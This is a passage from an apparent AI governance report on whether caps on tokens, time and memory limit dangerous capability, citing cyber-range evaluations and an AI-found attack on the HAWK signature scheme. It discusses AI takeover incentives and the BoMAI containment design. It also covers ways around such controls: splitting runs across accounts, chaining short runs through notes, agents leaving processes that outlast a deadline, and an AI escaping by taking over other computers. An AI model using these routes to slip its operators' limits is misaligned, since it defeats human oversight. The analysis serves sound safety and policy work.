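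The value of p can change abruptly between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. More attempts probably wouldn't have helped GPT-5.6 Sol much.

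The formula also assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer. When Brown and colleagues had a small Llama model try each of a set of mathematics problems 10,000 times, at least one answer was right for 98.44 percent of the problems. They then tried to select the right answer without an answer key, by taking the most common answer or by having a second model score each one. The best of these methods selected a right answer for 41.41 percent of the problems, hardly more than the 40.50 percent it got with 100 tries. Taking the most common answer, for example, will not select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand tries.

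Selecting a successful attempt takes almost no effort when a program can check the result, as with writing a formal proof or hacking into a computer. Automatic checks can also be wrong, and 11.3 percent of the software faults in the experiment had tests that gave inconsistent results. Even so, repeated attempts should help someone breaking into computers much more than someone designing a pathogen, who would need laboratory work to find out which of a thousand designs worked.

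### Longer runs

A longer run lets an agent explore and correct its mistakes. Evaluators usually cap the tokens an agent may use per attempt, to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 the cap rarely affected results, because agents tended to lose track of their work long before they reached it.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, raised the cap to 50 million tokens on a set of private hacking tasks. When the text grew too long for the model, software condensed the history so the run could continue. About 8 percent of the tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A run under the higher cap cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive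 cost less than $60.

AISI's wider follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, measures a model's ability by how long a task it can complete 80 percent of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. On narrow cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that length for the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

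*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds outside hacking by giving six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five other benchmarks. The models could reconsider and resubmit their answers, and a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
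|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are partly due to their high starting budgets. AISI found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25 percent. HealthBench is the real exception, since a budget 600 times larger hardly changed its scores. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the automated grader may have been unable to detect further improvement. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems.

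On some of these tests, repeated submissions helped much more when the model was told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Without feedback, models sometimes found a correct answer and then abandoned it, so counting only the last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten runs produced at least one correct answer on 61 percent of questions, while the single run answered 42 percent correctly. On FrontierMath, the ten runs did only slightly better on average, and they did worse for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. A limit on the number of attempts, with no limit on their length,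 would therefore restrict newer models less than older ones.

METR reached a different conclusion about long runs in late 2025. It had allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR raised the allowance to 32 million, its highest until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, and AISI acknowledged that its own result might not extend to all such work. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a year old, and AISI found that newer models make better use of large budgets, so METR's plateau may not hold for current models.

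At the other extreme, a provider could forbid written reasoning altogether. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests roughly this case ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer). Without a chain of thought, GPT-6 Astra still has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even this rough estimate shows that a strong model keeps much of its ability when it has to answer immediately.

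### Reading a chart with a logarithmic cost axis

Charts of results like these usually put performance on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor, often ten. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that a straight line rising across such a chart means compute is growing exponentially for constant gains, even though it looks like steady progress. Running a model repeatedly and keeping the best answer produces much the same line, so the line alone is not evidence of a clever method.

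Ord's main example is OpenAI's o3, which scored far higher than o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a few months after o1 came out. The most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would do one for $3. Ord estimated that the cost of a given result fell about fourfold a year, so o3's result would take around five years to become economical. It would take three years if run-time costs fell tenfold a year, the rate Epoch AI now guesses for training. In Ord's view, a better sign of progress is a steeper line or a higher plateau on a chart of score against cost, and a fair comparison tests both models at the same cost.

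By the same arithmetic, a cap on run-time compute has to be severe to lower average performance much. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. Halving the larger budget would lower the success rate only from 30 to about 25 percent, and cutting it by nine tenths would still leave it at about 12 percent. A cap can be more effective against a particular task, like The Last Ones, that no model AISI tested completes below a certain budget, though a better model may need less.

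Researchers also dispute how much recent progress comes from spending more. Ord points out that if the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of task they can complete, part of METR's upward trend reflects greater use of compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that total cost can rise for two reasons. Models may be doing bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same job. Only the second would make AI less competitive with people. The distinction matters less for a token cap, which would stop a large job in either case.

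### Copies that work together

Unlike independent attempts, copies that can exchange messages can divide the work and correct each other's mistakes. How much they gain depends on whether the work can be split. METR contrasts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which many copies could solve in parallel, with debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

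An attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, combined copies, long reasoning and a reliable check. A digital signature lets a computer verify who sent a message. An international team designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the scheme as experimental. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

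Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how several copies of the model Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK. They worked in a sandbox with mathematical software and access to published research. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two copies investigated the crucial idea, a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

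The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it reduces the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery put no one's data at risk.

A second result in the same report was harder to check. Anthropic had Mythos Preview look for a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model wouldn't try because it considered the problem hopeless. After some encouragement, it wrote a billion tokens and made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. The discovery took about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

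Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. If Mythos Preview had 10^11 active parameters, the billion tokens took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP by the 2N rule, or 1/500,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training threshold. Even if the true figure is ten or a hundred times higher, a regulator who watches only for large training runs would miss this use.

### What a test at one budget can establish

A test result holds only for the resources the model had, so AISI reports those resources with at least one of its results. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in AISI's own setup with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that are similar to those tested and take human experts 16 minutes. AISI adds that results under this token limit understate what the leading models can do.

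The number of attempts can matter as much as their length. Suppose a tester runs a hacking task five times at $10 a run, and the model has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding on each run. There is a 99.5 percent chance that all five runs fail. An attacker with the $100,000 that Anthropic spent on HAWK could buy 10,000 runs, and would almost certainly succeed if the attempts were independent and the attacker had a reliable way to check the results. The attacker would do worse if the attempts were correlated, but the tester can't determine from five failures whether they are.

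Test results also go out of date as prices fall. If the cost of run-time compute drops fourfold in a year, the same money buys two more doublings of compute, worth about 11 percentage points in AISI's illustration. Better models add to that gain. For models released over the past year, AISI found that cyber ability rose about 60 percent faster when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A tester who kept the smaller budget would underestimate both the current models' ability and how quickly models were improving.

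One remedy is to raise the budget until performance stops improving, but that may not be possible for every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on a set of short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI is working on ways to tell when a budget is large enough, and on forecasting the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. Another remedy is to base the budget on the resources an attacker might have. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model over a given period. The answer can support a safety argument if something prevents an attacker from using more resources than assumed.

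AISI and Irregular suggest measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and 5 percent of runs succeed, the cost per success is $200. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong, so the cost per success is lowest at some length in between. A sensible attacker would use that length, so a test at any other length overstates the cost of an attack.

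### Who can count the tokens

Run-time compute is easy to measure as long as the model runs on its provider's machines. The provider already counts tokens to bill for them, and its software can stop a run at any token count. In this respect, a token cap is more precise than any limit on training.

Deciding whose tokens to add together is difficult. If a provider allows each account 10 million tokens a day, one account needs 100 days to use a billion, but 100 accounts need only one day. Independent attempts are easy to split across accounts because none needs the results of another. Long runs are harder to split, but it is possible. The software in AISI's experiments replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary, and a user could carry such a summary to another account or to a different company's model. The provider would have to work out which accounts belong together from identity checks,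 payment details or the content of the requests, and it can't see what a customer does with other providers.

Caps also restrict legitimate users. Security researchers want to do work like the $100,000 project that exposed HAWK's weakness before anyone relied on it. A cap low enough to prevent a criminal from running such a project would also prevent researchers from doing so, unless the provider grants exceptions to customers it has checked.

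None of this applies to a model whose weights anyone can download. Its users run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't count tokens, enforce a cap or withdraw the model. They can also remove its safeguards. Running the model takes much less hardware than training it. A server with eight H100 chips, working at a tenth of its top speed, could write a billion tokens with a 10^11-parameter model in about three days, as long as the model fits in its memory. A company that rents out the server can measure hours of use, but can't easily tell what the tokens are for. Goemans and colleagues recommend rules for cloud companies, among other measures, but such rules wouldn't apply to someone who owns the server.

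How much this weakens a provider's cap depends on how far downloadable models lag behind. Extra run-time compute can make up part of the difference. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, a downloadable model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) indicates that the lag has since stayed about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November, roughly matches Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks. With that lag, a token cap on the strongest closed models would limit access to a given hacking ability for about half a year, until people could run a comparable model without a cap.

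## Time: deadlines, speed and length of task

A token cap does not determine how long the work takes. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of a model needs 231 days to write a billion tokens, while 14,000 copies working at once need 24 minutes. Time is therefore a separate limit, but people use the word for at least four quantities, and limiting one may not affect the others.

### Four quantities called time

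Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes to fix a bug in a program, and a skilled engineer would have taken three hours. The 20 minutes are clock time. At 50 tokens a second, the agent wrote 60,000 tokens, and because each depended on the ones before it, the work took 60,000 sequential steps. The three hours are the task's length in human terms. The fourth quantity is the span over which the agent pursues a result. If its developer trained it only to pass the tests by the end of the run, the span is 20 minutes. If it works to ensure that the program still runs properly a year from now, the span is a year, though the run may still take only 20 minutes.

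An operator can limit clock time with a timer that stops the process. Sequential steps are as easy to count as tokens, and a cap on them still holds when faster chips run more steps per minute. Human time is a property of the task, so an operator can only refuse long tasks or use the longest task a system completes as a measure of its capability. The span is the hardest to limit because it depends on what the system is trying to achieve, which developers influence through training but can't measure.

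### When a deadline holds

A deadline restricts an agent less if the agent can do more work before it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write working code on the first try. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains a model further. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. The pilot covered only one task and measured people working with AI rather than agents working alone, but it suggests that a fixed deadline, like a fixed compute cap, restricts models less as they improve.

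Adding machines also gets more work done before a deadline, but only up to a point, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl described in 1967. Let s be the share of a job in which every step needs the result of the step before. If n machines divide the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s is 10 percent, ten machines do the job 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred do it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times, but the speedup never reaches ten, however many machines are used. If the job takes one machine 100 hours, 45 machines can finish it in 12 hours, but no number can finish it in 10, because the sequential part alone takes that long.

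Here premise 3 follows from arithmetic, since extra chips can't make up for the missing time. But s depends on the method used, and another method may have a smaller sequential part. A faster chip also shortens that part. Anthropic's work on the AES cipher, described above, used a billion tokens over about a week. If each copy of the model wrote 50 tokens a second, about 33 copies must have been writing around the clock, so much of that research ran in parallel. Complexity theorists have results on which problems are hard to split up, but nobody knows s in advance for a task like finding a flaw in a cipher.

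Some sequential steps happen outside the computer. Cell cultures take days to grow however many chips the laboratory owns, so a one-week deadline would hinder someone developing a pathogen more than someone breaking into a network. But the deadline would have to apply to the whole project, and the operator of an AI model can't enforce it in somebody else's laboratory.

### Comparing AI with experts who have limited time

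Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a scale based on how long people have to do a task. To count as a t-AGI, a system has to outdo the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time t to spend on the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as recognizing objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at tasks that include taking exams, writing short articles and doing most of what white-collar workers do, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as founding a startup or writing a new operating system. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects can almost always be broken into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

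The time limit t applies only to the human. The AI has no time limit, and Ngo deliberately set aside how much compute it uses. In this report's terms, t is a level of capability rather than one of the system's resources. Ngo also defined a (t, n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

Ngo expected long tasks to be harder because staying coherent over a long period is difficult even for people, and because the longer a model works, the further it gets from situations like those in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more compute and more real time, which leaves less data to learn from. One commenter replied that the kind of work a person does in a month matters more than how long it takes. Summarizing an enormous book takes a person a month but might soon be easy for an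 AI. Spending the month working out design principles for a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, requires building up a web of new concepts, and the commenter thought that would stay beyond language models without new breakthroughs in algorithms. Ngo granted that AI wouldn't become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected those advances to come closer together than they otherwise would.

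### RE-Bench: who gains from more time

In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR compared AI agents with human experts given equal time. Their test, RE-Bench, had seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster on an AI chip. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they soon stopped making progress, while the people kept improving.

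This result is dated, because the agents ran on models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, but it is still useful for thinking about deadlines. An agent that has done nearly all it can after two hours loses little if the operator stops it then, so a two-hour deadline would have made little difference in 2024. The newer models in AISI's hacking tests were still improving after 50 million tokens, so a deadline limits them more, at least on that kind of work.

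### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure combines tasks of many lengths into one number. People with suitable skills attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Agents then attempt the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

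P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can run.

GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes from METR's report, was only 25 minutes. Those two points put b at about 0.8 and fix the rest of the curve:

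| Chance of success | Length of task for GPT-5, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 99% | half a minute |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | 12½ hours |

METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, so the top row is inferred from the curve. The upper rows are the relevant ones for an employer who needs dependable work. For a safety case, the bottom row matters more because an attacker can retry, although retrying helps less when failures are correlated.

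The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95 percent interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and the time a person would need for many of them was a guess. By May 2026 METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. In 2023 Ngo had guessed, very roughly, that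 it would be six or seven years before AI could stay coherent over several days.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent under every variation of the analysis. But the horizons themselves shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times are off by as much as people typically differ from one another. The doublings also don't all represent equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

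### Work that is harder to check

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Its human times come from people new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. The November update includes more open-ended work, where the results are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

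Companies' own data point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform inside the company. According to Udinmwen's summary, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

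Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam infers the horizons from general capability scores, and some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone to fulfill. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

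The figure a safety case should use depends on the harm. Breaking into a network is as easy to check as METR's original tasks, so the work-week figure is prudent there. Harms that depend on judgment or unwritten details are probably further off than the chart suggests. The gap between the two figures may shrink as developers find ways to train models on work that is hard to score.

### BoMAI: an agent whose rewards end with the episode

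A system can also be limited in how far into the future it pursues results. None of the measures above does this, and neither does a timer, because stopping a process doesn't change the goal it was pursuing. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that pursues results only over a short span. They were worried that a reinforcement learning agent maximizing its reward over a long future might do best by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and disabling the people who could take that control back.

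Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The work is divided into episodes of m steps. At step j, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of

r(j) + r(j+1) + ... + r(m−1)

which is the reward still to come in the current episode. Later episodes don't appear in the sum. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero. BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then every reward in the sum is fixed. Power over the outside world would therefore add nothing to it.

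BoMAI has to learn how its actions lead to rewards. It keeps a large collection of world-models, each a possible account of how the environment responds, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, which is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), proves that the probability of calling on the mentor falls toward zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. So a system limited to short episodes need not be weak, as long as the operator can judge its work before leaving the room.

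The proofs need two main assumptions. The first is that the possibilities BoMAI considers include the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting. Including every computable possibility would guarantee this, but BoMAI would then have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives, which no real computer could do. The second, needed for safety, is that an accurate world-model needs more storage than the true one if it falsely makes reward depend on what happens outside after the door opens. Such a model may fit all past episodes as well as the true one, and an agent that planned with it would have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less initial weight to models that need more storage. They support the second assumption with experiments but don't prove it. If it holds and the penalty on storage is strong enough, BoMAI will very probably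 settle on a model without the false link.

The argument is weaker when these assumptions don't hold. The result only covers BoMAI's eventual behavior, so in early episodes BoMAI may still plan with a wrong model. The result also requires a room from which no information escapes, but most agents now in use work over the internet and can affect the world before the episode ends. BoMAI by definition pursues only rewards within an episode, but a developer can't assume the same of a language model trained on short episodes.

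Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only BoMAI's incentives, not the consequences of its output. The operator leaves with BoMAI's text and may act on it. A research plan that impresses the operator but fails a year later earns the same reward as one that succeeds, because the reward is given before anyone knows the outcome. Shortening the span over which BoMAI seeks reward therefore removes a reason to seek power, but also any reward for results that take longer than an episode to appear.

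### How short runs join into long ones

BoMAI remembers all its earlier episodes, but its safety doesn't depend on forgetting them, because the limit is on what counts as reward. An ordinary deadline limits only how long a process runs, so memory can weaken it. An operating system can stop a program at a chosen second, so a time limit on one process is about as easy to enforce as any limit discussed so far. But if each run saves notes on what it has tried and the next run starts by reading them, ten one-hour runs come close to a single ten-hour run.

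Each handover takes time. Suppose each run needs 10 minutes to read the notes and pick up where the last one stopped. With a limit of one hour, 12 runs yield 10 hours of new work. With a limit of 15 minutes, the same work takes 120 runs, and with a limit of 10 minutes it never gets done. A deadline prevents chaining only if it is no longer than the time needed to catch up. Models read quickly, so such a deadline would probably have to be very short, and it would also rule out most useful work.

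Notes may not carry everything over from one run to the next. The commenter who brought up lidar argued that knowledge stored in a model's weights can do things that knowledge supplied as text can't. If so, a chain of runs would fall short of a person who has spent two months immersed in a problem. That is little reassurance for tasks like debugging or hacking, because much of what the next run needs is a list of what has already failed, which notes can record.

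A run can also have effects that outlast it, even if the agent leaves no notes. Before the timer stops it, an agent might start a program on another machine, schedule a job for the following week or email someone a request. To limit a whole project to ten hours, an operator has to find and stop these too, and control what each run leaves in storage for the next.

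## Memory and information

An AI system can have several kinds of memory. Its weights store what it learned in training, its context window holds what it is currently processing, and saved notes carry information from one run to the next. An operator can limit one kind without limiting the others. Information about the world is a separate resource, since a system with plenty of storage can still lack a fact its task requires.

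### Four kinds of memory

The weights hold what a language model learned in training. The context is the text the model can read at once, including its instructions, its own earlier output and the results of its tool calls. The cache holds numbers the model has already computed from the context, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. Persistent memory is the files or databases that the scaffold keeps between runs. The model can use them only when the scaffold copies part of them into the context.

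Meta publishes the configuration of its open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, so anyone can work out the sizes. The 70 billion weights take up 2 bytes each, or 140 GB in all, and the model can read 131,072 tokens at once. Each layer of the network has several key-value heads, which let the model refer back to earlier text. For every token, each of these heads adds two lists of numbers to the cache, a key and a value, and the head size is the length of each list:

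cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

*The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory* (2026) calculates that the key-value cache of Llama 3.1 70B takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or 43 GB for a full context. For each token, the model stores a key and a value for each of the 8 key-value heads in each of its 80 layers. Each key or value contains 128 numbers of 2 bytes each, so the total per token is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes.

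| Memory | Size for Llama 3.1 70B | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB | Until someone retrains the model |
| Context | 131,072 tokens, about 0.5 MB as plain text | One run |
| Cache | 43 GB when the context is full | One run |
| Persistent files | No fixed limit; about 4 bytes per token | Until someone deletes them |

All the runs on a server can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB of fast memory, which is enough for the weights and the caches of 11 full-length runs. Hardware memory therefore limits how many runs can go at once and how much each can read.

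A memory limit hardly restricts how many notes a model can save. A token saved as plain text takes about 1/80,000 of the space it needs in the key-value cache, so one gigabyte of disk holds about 250 million tokens, or 1,900 full contexts.

The cache is also shrinking. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model with 48 layers and 4 key-value heads, needs 98,304 bytes per token, according to The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models cheaply. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that needs about 2 percent of the usual cache for a context of a million tokens. With Llama's 80 layers, that would cut the cache from 328 GB to 6.6 GB. A million tokens is the most that Claude Fable 5 accepts, according to *Behold Mythos!*. A fixed limit on hardware memory thus allows much longer contexts than it did two years ago.

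### Cutting the context

When a run outgrows the context, the scaffold usually replaces the older text with a summary. To measure the effect, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 attempt 90 tasks in simulated apps, three times each, with contexts of various sizes. As the context shrank, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell much faster than the share solved at least once. A smaller context would therefore hinder an attacker who can retry much less than an employer who needs reliable work.

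To see where summarizing did harm, the researchers went back to 197 points at which the scaffold had written a summary. From each point they continued the run nine times with the summary and nine times with the original text. The summary made the rest of the run longer in 151 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. In 11 cases it lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Agents could often recover lost information by looking at the apps again, because the apps kept their state.

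However, recovery uses up steps. *T1* (2026) reports a training run in which a wrong setting caused 98.3 percent of full summaries to fail, leaving agents with a short fragment of their history. The agents repeated finished work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limits. A cap on context should therefore reduce capability more when time or steps are also capped.

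A small context does not necessarily limit how long an agent can work. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a scaffold that deletes the record of an action once its result is stored elsewhere. One session completed 89 tasks in a row over 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a fresh session for each task. However, the agent could do each task without remembering the others, so a single job that requires keeping many facts in context might go worse. Clearing stale material from the context can even help an agent. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that doing so improved performance on a search test by 29 percent and cut token use by 84 percent in a separate 100-turn test.

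### Adding memory between runs

Persistent memory matters most when a task depends on facts from earlier sessions. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built tasks in which an agent needs such a fact, such as the refund a customer had agreed to, and checked that the agent couldn't find it anywhere else. Agents without memory never succeeded at these tasks. On the easiest ones, every kind of memory tested raised success to between 55 and 100 percent. On tasks that needed no earlier facts, agents without memory already succeeded 83 to 100 percent of the time.

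Those tasks were designed to be impossible without memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in MemoryArena, a test of linked tasks over several sessions, agents with an active memory system completed over 80 percent of tasks, while agents with only a long context completed about 45 percent.

More memory can also make an agent worse. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compares three kinds of persistent memory with a method it calls anti-persistence. On new tasks, the persistent kinds averaged between 49.0 and 53.5 percent success, and anti-persistence averaged 59.9 percent. Storing general lessons worked less well than storing records of past runs in seven of nine settings. Mishra and Mishra found a related problem with facts that had changed between sessions. The agent's memory search returned the current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only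 30 of them. These agents often couldn't tell which memories to disregard.

Better models seem to make better use of persistent memory. When Anthropic had two of its models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to saved files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved the older Opus 4.8's. If this holds more widely, a ban on persistent memory will limit each new model more than the last, and tests on old models will understate the ban's effect on newer ones.

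An agent could still do a good deal under the ban. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the game's sequel without ever showing it a transcript of its earlier decisions. The scaffold instead assembled a fresh prompt of limited size for each decision. The agent won three of ten games at the lowest difficulty, where people win 16 percent, and six of ten when it could also look up stored strategy guides. With so few games, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But the agent could play a game of several hundred decisions with a strictly limited view of the past, because the state of the game contained most of what it needed.

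### The smallest dangerous computer

Memory limits are most likely to work on very small machines. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* proposes a counterpart to nuclear criticality safety, the field engineers use to work out how much uranium they can safely keep in one place. Its central tool would be a function that takes a computer's design, speed, memory and running time and returns whether a dangerous AI could run on it.

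The case for the Commodore 64 starts from three ways an AI might escape human control: manipulating people, which requires fluent language; manipulating its physical surroundings, which requires simulating them; or taking over other computers. A list of 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes uncompressed, more than the machine's 65,536 bytes of memory, and a person knows about twice as many words. Simulating a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules, with nine 4-byte numbers for each molecule at the start and the end, takes 72,000 bytes.

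These figures make language and simulation look out of reach, but they don't cover taking over other computers. Viruses have done that for decades, even though they are very small programs that can't talk or simulate anything. The argument therefore works only for a machine with no network connection.

Above the Commodore 64, the author's confidence falls off quickly:

| Computer | Memory | FLOP per second | The author's judgment |
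|---|---|---|---|
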